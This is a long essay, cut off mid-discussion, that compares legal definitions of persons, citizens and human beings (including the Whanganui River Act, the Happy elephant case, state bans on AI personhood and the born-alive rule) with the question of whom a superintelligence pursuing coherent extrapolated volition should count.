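# Legal definitions of persons and citizens as precedents for an AI's extrapolation base

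## The extrapolation base and the kinds of rule that fix a population

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. The AI would work out what human beings would want if they knew more and had longer to think, and would act only where those better-informed people would mostly agree. Its programmers would build it to do this rather than give it a list of good things to bring about. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay published by the Singularity Institute, an AI research group. It is still among the best-known proposals for what an extremely capable AI should aim at.

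The set of beings whose wishes an AI extrapolates is usually called its extrapolation base. Defining that set as "humanity" leaves open how to treat a six-month-old, a person with advanced dementia, a body frozen in the hope of revival or a chimpanzee. Lawmakers, judges and census officials have long had to settle similar questions in deciding who can own property, who is a citizen and who counts as a resident on a given day. Their rules have a record of awkward cases, which AI proposals do not yet have.

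### How CEV works

Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" points to box B even though his decision points to A. He applies the same idea to harder cases. Fred may want to kill Steve and believe that he has good reasons. A full view of his mind might show that the reasons are excuses for hatred, that Fred himself thinks hatred is a bad reason to kill, and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified. In that case, Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

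For a whole population, the machine estimates what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and "had grown up farther together", which accounts for people's influence on one another. It then looks for agreement among these wishes, considering their strength and clarity as well as how many people share them. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Preventing something requires less agreement than steering everybody into one narrow future.

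Where people would still disagree, the machine should leave them alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer account, uses pizza to make the point. Nearly everyone might want protection from a runaway machine that turns people into paperclips, and nobody needs the machine to settle the best topping. (The forum LessWrong hosts a version of the article, credits it to Yudkowsky and others, and dates the last edit to August 2023.)

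Arbital presents CEV as far too hard a target for a first advanced AI and suggests it for a second one, after a more limited machine has dealt with the immediate danger. The proposal is a long way from engineering, but it still needs a stated population. Yudkowsky writes that finding out what humanity wants takes a starting procedure, the "initial dynamic", which must be "well-defined in an engineering sense". The procedure takes minds as its input, perhaps through a complete readout of each person's brain state, so someone has to specify whose minds to include. Seth Baum calls this question "standing" and argues that designers cannot leave it to the machine.

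The choice of base also changes the output, because agreement is measured within a group. Suppose eight in ten living people would endorse a plan. If the base also includes an equal number of dead people, all of whom would have rejected it, support falls to four in ten by a crude headcount.

### Whom the proponents would include

Yudkowsky briefly answers that programmers should start from "humanity's billions as they exist today". In his proposal, the majority of extrapolated volitions can then choose whether to "extend citizenship to chimpanzees" when the starting procedure rewrites itself.

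Yudkowsky argues for including all living humans with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda programmers, clever enough to build such a machine and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, advise an unbeliever who is building one. They would like him to extrapolate only Muslims, but they know he would never agree, so the best advice they can give him is to include the whole world. The unbeliever would give them the same advice. Yudkowsky also dislikes giving wiser and kinder people more weight, which he says "smacks of disenfranchisement". He thinks programmers who wrote their own definition of wisdom into the machine would be taking over the world by proxy.

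Yudkowsky discusses infants when explaining why the machine should not extrapolate each individual separately. A six-month-old does not itself plan to become an adult; that plan comes from its genes and its parents. Extrapolated alone, the infant might become a vastly more capable infant rather than an adult. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might lack the complexity to want what the rest of us would call rescue. Yudkowsky would rather let everyone's volitions decide together, perhaps by requiring some minds to mature first, as a six-year-old would have to reach eighteen before choosing where to go next. That protects infants through other people's wishes. It is less clear whether their own wishes also count, though the phrase "billions as they exist today" presumably includes them.

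The base can shrink as well as grow. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and he declines to prohibit this in the starting procedure. If he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he says, "I would get at least three Wrong." His safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the outcome and can only approve it or stop the machine.

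Nick Bostrom, who discusses CEV in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), treats it as a schematic that does not specify which people "humanity" includes. Arbital gives more detail, starting with the reasons for leaving other mammals out. If caring about mammals is right, extrapolated humans will come to that view and act on it, whereas putting mammals in the base from the start could make a mistake permanent. The animals' extrapolated wishes might also be appalling. In Arbital's example, they outvote humans and choose to become god-emperors over other, suffering animals. Another reason is political. Someone who cares about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them, and people who don't care could fairly object to a rule that uses their share too.

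Arbital concedes that the fear of a permanent mistake and the fear of appalling wishes would equally support a clique of programmers who wanted to extrapolate only themselves, so the choice of population has to rest on the political argument. Nonhuman mammals do not sponsor or permit the project, and they will not turn against people who seem bent on taking over the world. Sapient beings elsewhere in the universe are not here to withdraw their support either, and their values might be as alien as a parasitic wasp's.

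Excluding the dead is harder to justify, because their wishes are less likely to be alien and some of them, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, contributed to the work. Arbital replies that "the people who are still alive" is a simple Schelling boundary, meaning one obvious enough for people to settle on without negotiation, and that it includes everyone in the current political process. It adds that a supermajority could later choose to extrapolate the dead physicist Leo Szilard.

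Yet Arbital would include very young children, uncontacted tribes and "retrievable cryonics patients" (people preserved by freezing whose minds a future technology could recover). None of them can support or oppose an AI project any more than Szilard can. Arbital argues that ignoring powerless living people is more of a jerk's act than ignoring powerless dead ones, that these people will be present in the future in question, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. These reasons are not applied very consistently, since mammals will also be present in that future and the dead also have relatives. Simplicity seems to be the main reason, but it is a reason to expect agreement on a boundary and has little bearing on who deserves a say.

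A reader's comment under the article disputes that expectation. Alice wants equal weight for each living person, Bob for every creature that a machine could plausibly extrapolate, and Dennis for every human who has ever lived. Carol, who is rich, wants weight by present influence, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for future generations. The commenter thinks none of these boundaries is obvious enough to end the argument. Equal weighting would also reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, which would give them a reason not to cooperate.

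Arbital includes a fallback in case most of humanity turns out to be selfish to the core. People who contributed to the project vote, through their extrapolated wishes, to accept or reject the result of extrapolating everyone's wishes. If they reject it, the machine runs the extrapolation again on all existing humans, but leaves out any parts of them that would ignore other people's welfare if they held unchecked power.

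In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret objects to restricting the base to living humans by comparing it to a version of CEV that extrapolates only the chief executive of the winning laboratory, or only men. If a wider base were available, nobody would gamble on men coming to care about women's interests as much as their own after ideal reflection. Moret argues that a base limited to humans takes the same gamble with animals and future digital minds, and that the risk to them is greater, given what humans already do to animals in factory farms. Moret therefore proposes including all sentient beings in the base, but grants that other reasons might outweigh the case for doing so in practice.

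The comparison weakens Arbital's assurance that extrapolated humans will resolve the matter if it needs resolving. It is less effective against the political argument, because women left out of such a scheme could protest and resist, while hens cannot. The real disagreement is over whether that difference should matter morally.

Some recent work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right aims, does not adopt CEV. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that it is not very useful to picture humanity as having a hidden goal that AI must help people discover. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, move from what people actually choose to something more idealised, as CEV does, but object that CEV is "volitional all the way down" and requires solving the entire extrapolation problem. They would first set minimum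 standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, prefer many legitimate centres of oversight to a single one, with communities keeping control of their own idea of a good life.

The membership question remains even if we give up CEV, because a community that sets the standard for its own AI has to know who its members are. Kazeev and Phan observe that an AI "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice follows whichever people happened to be sampled within the annotation budget. Those people are a sort of extrapolation base, though nobody chose them on principle.

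### Pointing at a population and stating a property

A designer can tell a machine which beings to consult by stating a property, such as the capacity to suffer, and including every being that has it. The designer can also point to a particular group, such as the people living on Earth at noon on a certain day, whatever they have in common. A rule that states a property requires some way of telling who has it. For example, a teacher who buys lunch for everyone in the room doesn't need to know who is hungry, but a teacher who buys lunch only for the hungry does.

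Moret defines the extrapolation base by a property, sentience. The base can therefore include beings that do not exist yet, which is much of its appeal, but an error in the account of sentience would wrongly admit or exclude beings wherever the rule applies. Yudkowsky defines his base by pointing to a group, human beings, so he does not have to say what about them makes their wishes count. This fits his general distrust of programmers who write down moral principles.

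Pointing at a population always relies on some properties, however. Someone who points at "the people who are still alive" relies on notions of what a person is and what being alive means. These notions need defining only for borderline cases, such as a foetus, a patient whose heart stopped a minute ago, or a frozen body, and almost everyone falls outside them. Pointing therefore leaves less to define, and what remains is the kind of case on which courts have done most of their work on the subject. Pointing also needs a reference date for fixing membership, since people are born and die while the machine is running.

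### Five kinds of rule

Legal rules of membership, and the proposals above, can be sorted by what gets a candidate in:

- A property rule admits whatever has a stated feature. The height bar at a fairground ride is one.
- An event rule admits whoever has undergone a dated event, as when a school invites everyone who graduated in 1998 to a reunion.
- A lineage rule admits the descendants of existing members. Family gatherings often work this way.
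- A list rule admits whoever is entered on a roll or register. The doorman at a wedding looks for a name and doesn't ask whether the couple ought to have invited its owner.
- An admission rule lets existing members or their officials admit newcomers by a procedure, such as a club's vote on a candidate whom two members have proposed.

Lineage and admission rules both presuppose existing members, so the first members have to come from a property, an event or a list. Yudkowsky remarks of his starting procedure that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", and the same is true of a population. His own scheme uses a property (being human) and an event (birth before the reference date, with no death since) to select the first members, and an admission rule to cover the chimpanzees.

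Most working systems mix these kinds of rule in a similar way. Many also need a default rule for people whose status the ordinary rules or the evidence don't settle.

### Five tests

Five questions help in comparing such rules. The first is whether the rule gives an answer for everyone. "People who contributed to the project" does badly here, since it is unclear whether a taxpayer or the author of an old textbook contributed. "Living humans" gives a clear answer for billions of people, but not for frozen embryos or cryopreserved people. A gap matters more for an AI than for a club, because the AI will treat the people left in the gap in some way whether or not anyone has decided how.

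Rules that fix a population differ in whether someone can apply them from observable facts. A rule based on birth is easy to apply because births have witnesses and dates, but there is no agreed way to measure sentience. Arbital's fallback depends on what a person would do with unchecked power, which no official could look up. A superintelligence might judge such things much better than an official can, but its programmers must write the rule, and check that the machine has understood it, before they have a superintelligence to help them.

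Rules also have to resist manipulation by people who would gain from it. If every humanlike mind counted equally and software could run such minds, one person with enough computers could make a trillion copies of himself and outvote everyone else. An event rule with a past reference date is much safer because people can't change when they were born, though they can forge birth records. A list is reliable only if its keeper is honest. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's initial conditions, and a membership rule that is easy to manipulate would give them one.

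Another test is whether the rule gives the same answer when science changes. Calling a patient "retrievable" is a forecast about technology. A patient whom today's experts consider beyond recovery may be recoverable with better tools, so the rule's answer would change even though the patient had not. A rule based on sentience would change its answer with each new theory of consciousness. That might be an improvement if the new theory is right, but a population that changes with scientific opinion is a poor foundation for a machine meant to act on that population's agreement.

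Arbital argues that wrongful exclusion is easier to correct than wrongful inclusion. Humans who wrongly left mammals out of the extrapolation base could bring them in later, whereas mammals wrongly let in would have a vote on their own removal. This argument works only if the people inside come to want the correction, and Moret gives reasons to doubt that they would. It also does not account for what happens to the outsiders in the meantime. Someone whom an official wrongly strikes from a register can often go to court and argue the point in person, but a being outside the extrapolation base has to wait for an insider to take up its case.

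## Legal persons, natural persons and human beings

The word "persons" is too broad for an extrapolation base defined as "all living persons", because lawyers call anything that can hold rights or duties a person. A natural person is a human being, but a legal person can also be a company, a city or, in New Zealand, a river. Legislators and judges have written at length about which non-humans count as legal persons, but much less about who counts as a human being, which an AI designer would most need to know.

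### A status granted for a purpose

Davis, in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, says that having one legal right or one legal duty is enough to be a legal person. Davis writes for the Nonhuman Rights Project, which sues on behalf of animals and so has a reason to favor a broad definition. Under Utah's pet trust statute, for example, a pet is like a legal person only for the purpose of ensuring that money left for its care is spent on its care. Legislatures can grant some of the rights and duties of personhood without the rest, so a pet with a trust still can't vote, marry or sign a lease.

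Companies have a much larger bundle of rights and duties. They own property, sign contracts and pay for harm they cause. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that they lack other rights, such as voting. They also lack habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner can make a jailer justify the detention. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals observed that nobody can hold a company in custody, and described corporations as "legal constructs through which human beings act". A company's personhood serves the people behind it by letting them own a factory or sue a supplier in a single name.

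An AI that consulted every legal person would therefore count a shareholder once as herself and again through every company she part-owned. Anyone who wanted more influence could pay a filing fee to register another company, which raises the same problem as the man with a trillion software copies of himself.

New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled the historical claims of Whanganui Iwi, a Māori people, against the Crown over the Whanganui River. *Fluid Personality* (Collins and Esterling, 2019) describes it as the first legislation in the world to declare a river a legal person. Te Awa Tupua is the river as a living whole, from the mountains to the sea, including its "physical and metaphysical elements". It has all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person.

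The river can't exercise its rights itself, so the Act creates an office of two people, Te Pou Tupua, to act in its name. The iwi (tribes) with interests in the river nominate one person, a government minister nominates the other, and the nominators jointly appoint both. The office-holders must act in the river's interests. They look after its land and take responsibility for its liabilities, but they aren't personally liable for what they do in good faith.

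The Act limits its grant of "all the rights". Existing private property rights in the river survive, as do rights to its water and fish, unless the Act expressly provides otherwise. Officials must treat the river as a public authority under the Resource Management Act 1991, as an institution when it applies to register as a charity, and as a registered collector under the Protected Objects Act 1975. For tax purposes, the river and its two-person office are the same person. Each classification only determines how officials apply a particular statute and doesn't depend on a view about what the river really is.

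New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua Act 2017 defines the Whanganui River in detail, including its tributaries, connected lakes and wetlands, and its bed, which in turn includes the subsoil, the plants attached to it and the airspace above the water. The Act defines Whanganui Iwi as every individual descended from someone who exercised customary rights over the river after 6 February 1840 by virtue of descent from one of three named ancestors. It specifies that descent can be through birth, legal adoption or Māori customary adoption, but it does not define "individual".

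The Whanganui River shows that something can have interests without having wishes. Yudkowsky's procedure takes minds as its input, and a river doesn't have one. But the Act offers a way to protect something that can't speak, by having two parties who may well disagree appoint people with a legal duty to act for it. Arbital's argument for leaving animals out of the extrapolation base relies instead on well-informed humans choosing to look after them.

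### Happy the elephant

In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project petitioned for habeas corpus on behalf of Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for more than 40 years, and asked the courts to move her to a sanctuary. It relied on essentially undisputed expert evidence that elephants have self-awareness, long-term memory and empathy and can solve problems. It did not claim that the zoo had broken any animal welfare law. In effect, it proposed that any being that is autonomous and cognitively complex enough should have a right to bodily liberty.

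The majority of the New York Court of Appeals ruled against Happy. Habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans", the judges wrote, and an animal species' intelligence or autonomy does not determine whether it can use the writ. They said that the writ ends in release, whereas Happy could only be moved from one enclosure to another, and that a ruling for her would also cast doubt on farming, medical research and pet ownership. They also said nobody had offered a workable standard for deciding which species qualify. From one dissent they could tell only that elephants qualify and ants do not, which left the status of dolphins, dogs, pigs and chickens unresolved.

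The majority also argued that legal persons can usually bear duties as well as hold rights, which companies can do and elephants can't. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because a newborn baby can't bear duties either. The judges reply that humans as a species have the capacity for duties even if some members do not, but that makes the argument depend entirely on species membership.

The majority's worry about standards is harder to answer. In her dissent, Judge Rivera based the right to liberty on autonomy, and the majority replied that she had not defined the term and that it could apply to a vast number of species. They also did not want a court to interpret "the relevant 'science'" to decide who deserves liberty. A rule based on autonomy has the same weaknesses as one based on sentience, and an AI designer who adopted it would have no later court to correct mistakes.

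Judge Wilson, also dissenting, thought the argument over the word "person" was a distraction. Courts had used the writ to free enslaved people when the law classed them as chattels, and to help women and children who had no separate legal existence. In his view, "this has never been done before" is an argument against all progress. The majority called the comparison with enslaved people odious.

The history supports Wilson's point that existing legal status is a bad test for membership, since a judge who asked only whom the law already recognised as a full person would have rejected enslaved people's claims. It also supports the majority, because a judge who asked whether enslaved people were human beings would have got the right answer. The cases Wilson cites are good reasons to prefer "human being" to "legal person" in a membership rule, but they don't show that the rule should include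 elephants. That needs a separate moral argument, and Wilson takes one from Jeremy Bentham, who held that the question is whether a being can suffer.

Wilson also separates the power to confer rights, which elephants lack, from the ability to hold them. We confer rights on animals all the time. He agrees that humans should have greater rights than elephants, "if only because we make the rules", which is close to Arbital's political argument for leaving mammals out of the extrapolation base. Membership of the base is closer to making the rules than to being protected by them. So someone could accept Wilson's whole dissent and move Happy to the sanctuary without giving her a say in what a superintelligence does.

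Other courts have not followed him. The Colorado Supreme Court ruled 6–0 against five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. According to the ABA Journal's *Animal Law*, the case depended on "whether an elephant is a person".

### The bans on AI personhood

New York's majority told animal advocates to take their arguments to the legislature. Utah's legislature acted first, with a 2024 bill restricting legal personhood. Davis reports that the bill's author cited the progress of Happy's case as one reason for it. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects, among other things.

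By September 2026, legislators had introduced bills to ban AI personhood in twelve states and enacted them in four (AI Frontiers, *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, 2026). Idaho came first, in 2022, with a law that denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" (Idaho Legislature, *Idaho Legislation*, 2022). North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures*, 2023) and Tennessee's in April 2026 (Tennessee General Assembly, *HB 849*, 2025). *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June 2026, so published counts differ.

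The movement has had mixed results elsewhere. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but the bill's record ends on 21 April without enactment (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *HB 3546*, 2026). Several of the sponsor's AI proposals failed that session, and he told High Plains Public Radio that he would look at bringing some of them back (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). A Kentucky representative has requested a bill for 2027 because she wants to stop criminals from claiming that an AI system is responsible (LEX 18, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*).

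AI was often an afterthought in the early bills. Idaho's law predates ChatGPT, and public discussion at the time was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. A Washington legislator introduced his bill three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. His list of eleven forbidden categories is identical to those in bills from South Carolina and Missouri, and The Regulatory Review traces the accompanying definitions to Utah's law. Legislators can copy such a list without a theory of what its items have in common.

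The bans change little for now, because AI systems were not legal persons before them. They mainly constrain judges, who might otherwise recognise AI personhood as they develop the common law. The Nonhuman Rights Project sued over Utah's statute in January 2025, arguing that the legislature had taken over the courts' job. The state asked the court to dismiss the case, which was still pending in June 2026.

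How much the bans forbid depends on what "personhood" means. If having one right is enough for personhood, as Davis holds, then a Utah court that enforces a pet trust may already be recognising a dog as a legal person, which the statute forbids. A court would probably avoid that result by reading "legal personhood" as requiring more than one right. Idaho's legislators explicitly protected companies, adding that nothing in the section revokes the status of any legal or business entity that Idaho law recognised as a legal person before 1 July 2022. Read literally, this reference date leaves out a company founded a week later. That probably doesn't matter, since companies aren't on the forbidden list, but a designer would want to find such an ambiguity before an AI has to interpret the definition.

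Supporters of some form of AI personhood mostly want it for a limited purpose. AI Frontiers describes a proposal by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who think advanced AI systems might need to own property and make contracts so that courts have something to take away when the systems cause harm. The AI would not have to be conscious, just as a company doesn't have to be conscious to pay a fine. However, an AI might use property rights to accumulate power, and its makers might use its personhood to escape blame. Letting AIs vote would be much worse, because a company could create more voters by copying its AIs. These arguments concern particular rights, so it makes sense to consider each right separately. An AI could hold a bank account for liability purposes without anyone consulting its wishes about the future of humanity.

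Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject both halves of the case. They distinguish "natural" personhood, which they ground in consciousness, from the "juristic" personhood of companies. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood. They also think the swarm-like nature of frontier systems makes this problem worse. The point about swarms matters to an extrapolation base whatever one thinks about consciousness, because giving each member equal weight requires counting the members, and it is unclear whether a thousand running copies of a model are a thousand candidates or one.

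Some newer bills go further and make a factual claim. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient as a matter of law. When asked how he could be sure, its sponsor cited the doctrine that humans bear God's image and told reporters that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. He bases personhood on the kind of being, regardless of what it can do, as the New York judges did with elephants. This is a coherent rule for assigning legal status, but it provides no evidence about whether a machine feels anything.

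A designer should keep these two sorts of clause apart. "AI systems are not in the base" is a decision, which might turn out to be unjust but which no discovery can make false. If the clause instead says "AI systems are not sentient", it makes a claim about the world, and a superintelligence might find that the claim is wrong. Its instructions would then conflict with its knowledge. The Regulatory Review suggests that legislators add an expiry date, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. Both would work for a state legislature, because it will still exist in ten years to reconsider the law. They are harder to copy in an AI, because only the beings included by the original clause would conduct the review.

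### Defining a human being

All these rules depend on the term "human being", and most of them leave it undefined. New York's Agriculture and Markets Law defines an animal as "every living creature except a human being". Utah's list ends with "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being" (a domain is biology's broadest grouping of living things). Officials can apply both without a definition because they can tell human beings from other living things.

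People have deliberately denied that others were fully human, however. Judge Wilson's dissent begins with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the Bronx Zoo displayed in its monkey house in 1906. The New York Times wrote that scientists did not rate his race high "in the human scale". Protests by African American ministers forced his release, and he later killed himself. A better definition of "human" would not have helped him much, because powerful people treated being human as a matter of degree. A rule for membership in the extrapolation base should not allow degrees of being human.

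The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025), as first filed, defines a human being as "an individual living member of the species, homo sapiens", including the unborn "from fertilization to full gestation". It also defines a natural person as a living member of the species, but omits the clause about the unborn. The bill defines life as the condition that distinguishes animals from inorganic matter, including the capacity for growth and reproduction. Read strictly, the reproduction requirement would exclude sterile animals such as mules. The drafters apparently did not trust the definition to keep machines out, because they explicitly excluded artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine".

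Legislators then amended the bill in *SB 837* (2026) to remove the definition of a human being, and the enacted law defines only what a "person" is not. Removing the definition was probably wise, since it would have applied to every statute in the state's code that mentions human beings. Utah's legislators have taken a narrower approach. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a Utah provision in which "another human being" includes an unborn child at any stage of development, and another that treats unborn and born persons alike with regard to the right to life.

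Even the short law that Tennessee kept has a hard case. Suppose a future technology recovers one of the cryonics patients Arbital mentions by scanning the frozen brain and running the result on a computer. The patient's family might say he is back, but under Tennessee's law he is not a person because he is a software program.

The definition that the legislators dropped would have been hard to apply sooner. Laboratories can clone a mammal by moving the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed. This process uses no sperm and involves no fertilisation, so it is unclear whether a human embryo made this way would be a human being "from fertilization".

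A judge who reads statutes by their purpose would probably conclude that the legislators wanted to include developing humans at every stage. They wrote "fertilization" because every human embryo they had in mind began that way. The cloned embryo is the same sort of organism and could in principle develop in the same way, and nothing suggests that the legislators would have wanted to treat it differently, so the judge would include it. The statute's wording also supports this reading, because the clause about fertilization only illustrates a broader phrase about living members of the species.

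The literal reading can be reasonably defended. The legislators chose a word with a plain biological meaning, and people who have to obey a law should be able to rely on its words. The legislators never considered cloning, so a judge who says what they would have wanted is guessing, and may be making new law while claiming to interpret the old one. If the result is bad, the legislature can amend the statute. This defense is strongest where breaking the law is a crime and a legislature is sitting, and weaker where nobody can amend the statute in time.

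The purposive method has limits too. Researchers can grow structures from stem cells, without egg or sperm, that imitate parts of early embryonic development. Asking about purpose doesn't settle whether these structures are human beings, because the answer seems to depend on a biological forecast of whether they could ever develop into a baby. Calling a frozen patient "retrievable" is a similar forecast.

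An AI built on CEV would lean strongly towards interpreting instructions by their purpose, since it is meant to give Fred the diamond he wants rather than the box he asked for. But it could not interpret its own membership clause by working out what humanity would want the clause to mean, because it needs the clause to know whose wishes to work out. It would have to follow the clause's literal wording or ask what the drafters intended. Asking the drafters would let a few programmers decide the hard cases for everyone, which is the kind of power Yudkowsky wanted to deny them.

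## The born-alive rule and legal death

An AI told to consult "living human beings" has to know when a human being starts and stops living. English law had answered the first question by the seventeenth century, because judges had to decide who could be the victim of a murder. Sir Edward Coke, whose writings later judges treated as authoritative, held that killing a child in the womb was a grave offence but not murder. If the child was born alive and then died of the injury, it was murder, because the law then regarded the child as "a reasonable creature". Blackstone and Hale repeated the requirement of live birth. The California Supreme Court's *Keeler v. Superior Court* (1970) quotes all three and mentions an earlier dissenter, Bracton, who wrote in the thirteenth century that killing a formed or animated foetus was homicide. No reported case seems to have followed him.

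The born-alive rule is an event rule under which legal personhood begins at live birth, but it also covers injuries inflicted before then. In Coke's view, a man who hits a pregnant woman in March has not committed murder if her baby is stillborn. If the baby is born alive in April and dies of the blow in May, he may be guilty of murder, although the baby was not yet a person when he hit her.

### Signs of life

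Judges then had to define "born alive". In an infanticide case of 1834, the court told the jury that a child had to be wholly in the world but need not have breathed, since many children born alive take some time to breathe. Other judges pointed out that a child may start breathing before birth is complete, so air in the lungs does not prove a live birth. Some looked for an independent circulation, which a baby can have while the cord is still attached. Coke did not require a cry, because a child might be born mute, and Blackstone thought crying was the strongest evidence but not the only kind. In *Doe v. Roe* (1875), a Delaware Superior Court judge told jurors that live birth was a fact the defendant had to prove with credible testimony.

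Modern definitions turn this case law into a checklist. Under the United States Code (1 U.S.C. § 8), a baby is born alive if, after complete expulsion or extraction from the mother, it breathes or has a heartbeat, a pulsating umbilical cord or definite movement of voluntary muscles, whether or not the cord has been cut. The World Health Organization's definition, which statisticians use to count births, lists nearly the same signs. Both definitions include a baby born far too early whose heart beats for a minute, but exclude a healthy foetus a day before delivery.

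However, even birth takes time. In *People v. Chavez* (California, 1947), a woman gave birth into a toilet at night and the baby bled to death through the untied cord. The surgeon who did the autopsy admitted that the baby might have breathed only while its head was out and the rest of its body was not. The court held that a viable child in the process of being born is already a human being under homicide law. This ruling extends the born-alive rule by a few minutes or hours, a much smaller grey area than most membership rules have.

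### Why the rule outlived its reason

The rule seems to have started as an answer to a problem of proof. *Commonwealth v. Cass* (1984), a decision of the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, traces the reasoning to a 1348 case in which it was difficult to know whether the defendant "killed the child or not". Nobody could be sure that a foetus had been alive when the blow landed. Stillbirth was also common enough for judges to presume that an unborn child would have been born dead. *Is the Intentional Killing of an Unborn Child Homicide?* (Webb, 1971) attributes this presumption to high death rates before antisepsis and to poor delivery procedures.

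The Massachusetts judges took Coke's second rule as further evidence for this account. They reasoned that if a prenatal injury becomes murder when the child is born alive and then dies of it, prenatal injuries as such can't have been legally irrelevant. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the rule also fits the view that murder requires the death of a person and that a foetus is not a person.

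By 1969 doctors could often say exactly how a foetus had died. That February Robert Keeler, who was divorcing his wife, stopped her car on a mountain road in Amador County, California. He saw that she was pregnant by another man, said "I'm going to stomp it out of you", and drove his knee into her abdomen. Surgeons delivered a stillborn girl with a fractured skull. She weighed five pounds, and experts put her chance of surviving a premature birth that day at 75% to 96%. Prosecutors charged Keeler with murder, which California law defined as the unlawful killing of a "human being".

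The California Supreme Court ruled by five to two that Keeler could not stand trial for murder. The statute's definition of murder dated from 1850, and the judges presumed that legislators who used a common-law phrase wanted its common-law meaning. The commissioners who revised the code in 1872 had also written a note saying that a child in the womb was not a "human being" under that definition. The majority accepted the prosecution's argument that medicine had since greatly improved premature babies' chances of survival. But they thought that only the legislature could expand the definition of a crime, and that Keeler had no fair warning that the law would call his act murder.

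Justice Burke, dissenting, replied that the legislature had used a broad term and left the courts to apply it. He compared this to deciding when life ends: nobody can murder a corpse, but doctors can now resuscitate people whom earlier doctors would have considered dead. A court would not acquit someone who killed an apparently drowned child just because everyone in 1648 would have thought the child already dead. Burke also ridiculed the idea that Keeler had consulted Coke, Blackstone or Hale before he attacked.

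Burke is more persuasive on how to read an old word when the facts behind it change. The majority's argument is stronger for criminal law, where people need fair warning of what is punishable, but a membership clause for an AI punishes nobody, so its designer has little reason to keep an old meaning on that ground. The majority's other concern, who has the authority to update the clause, still applies.

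California's legislature used its authority within about three months. As Webb recounts, Assemblyman Craig Biddle first proposed defining a foetus of twenty weeks or more as a human being under the law of murder and manslaughter. Another member, Leo Ryan, objected to defining human life piecemeal and wanted a committee to study it. In the Senate, George Deukmejian suggested, to satisfy those who disliked the definition, that the bill make it possible to murder a foetus without calling it a human being. The final text defines murder as the unlawful killing of "a human being, or a fetus", at any stage of pregnancy, with exceptions for lawful abortions and for acts to which the mother consented. It does not change the law of manslaughter.

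The legislators disagreed about what a human being is, but Deukmejian's change got most of them the result they wanted by naming the disputed case separately. A membership clause could also name foetuses or frozen patients separately and leave the main term to its ordinary meaning.

The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts later ruled, by four to three, that a viable foetus is a "person" under the state's vehicular homicide law, a step that California's judges had refused to take. In November 1982 Daniel Cass's car had hit a pedestrian who was eight and a half months pregnant, and the foetus had died in the womb. The majority argued that if ignorance was the reason for the old rule, better evidence should end it. Both sides agreed that doctors had heard a heartbeat after the collision. The majority applied the new rule only to later deaths, so it did not cover Cass. Justice Wilkins, for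 the dissenters, said of the majority's reading, "I would never have guessed it." He also asked how judges who believed that the legislature had included foetuses all along could exempt Cass.

The majority reasoned that whatever human parents conceive must be human, and so must be a person. That reasoning also applies to a six-week embryo, but the judges limited their decision to viable foetuses because the facts of the case didn't require them to go further.

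Other courts kept the older rule. In *Meadows v. State* (1987), three years after *Cass*, the Arkansas Supreme Court held that killing a viable foetus was not murder, and listed many states that agreed. By then the rule had justifications unrelated to medieval medicine. Legislatures had written statutes that assumed the rule, and some had added separate offences for killing a foetus. Judges were reluctant to create crimes. Birth is also easy to establish and is usually recorded in a certificate.

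### Human without being a person

In *Attorney General's Reference No 3 of 1994* (1997), the House of Lords, then England's highest court, kept birth as the threshold but had to say what a foetus is before birth. The facts resembled those of *Keeler*, except that the child was born alive. A man stabbed his pregnant girlfriend between the 22nd and 24th weeks of her pregnancy. She recovered, but 17 days later she went into labour and gave birth to a daughter, who lived for 121 days and died from the effects of her premature birth. The father had already been sentenced to four years for wounding the mother, and prosecutors then charged him with murdering the child.

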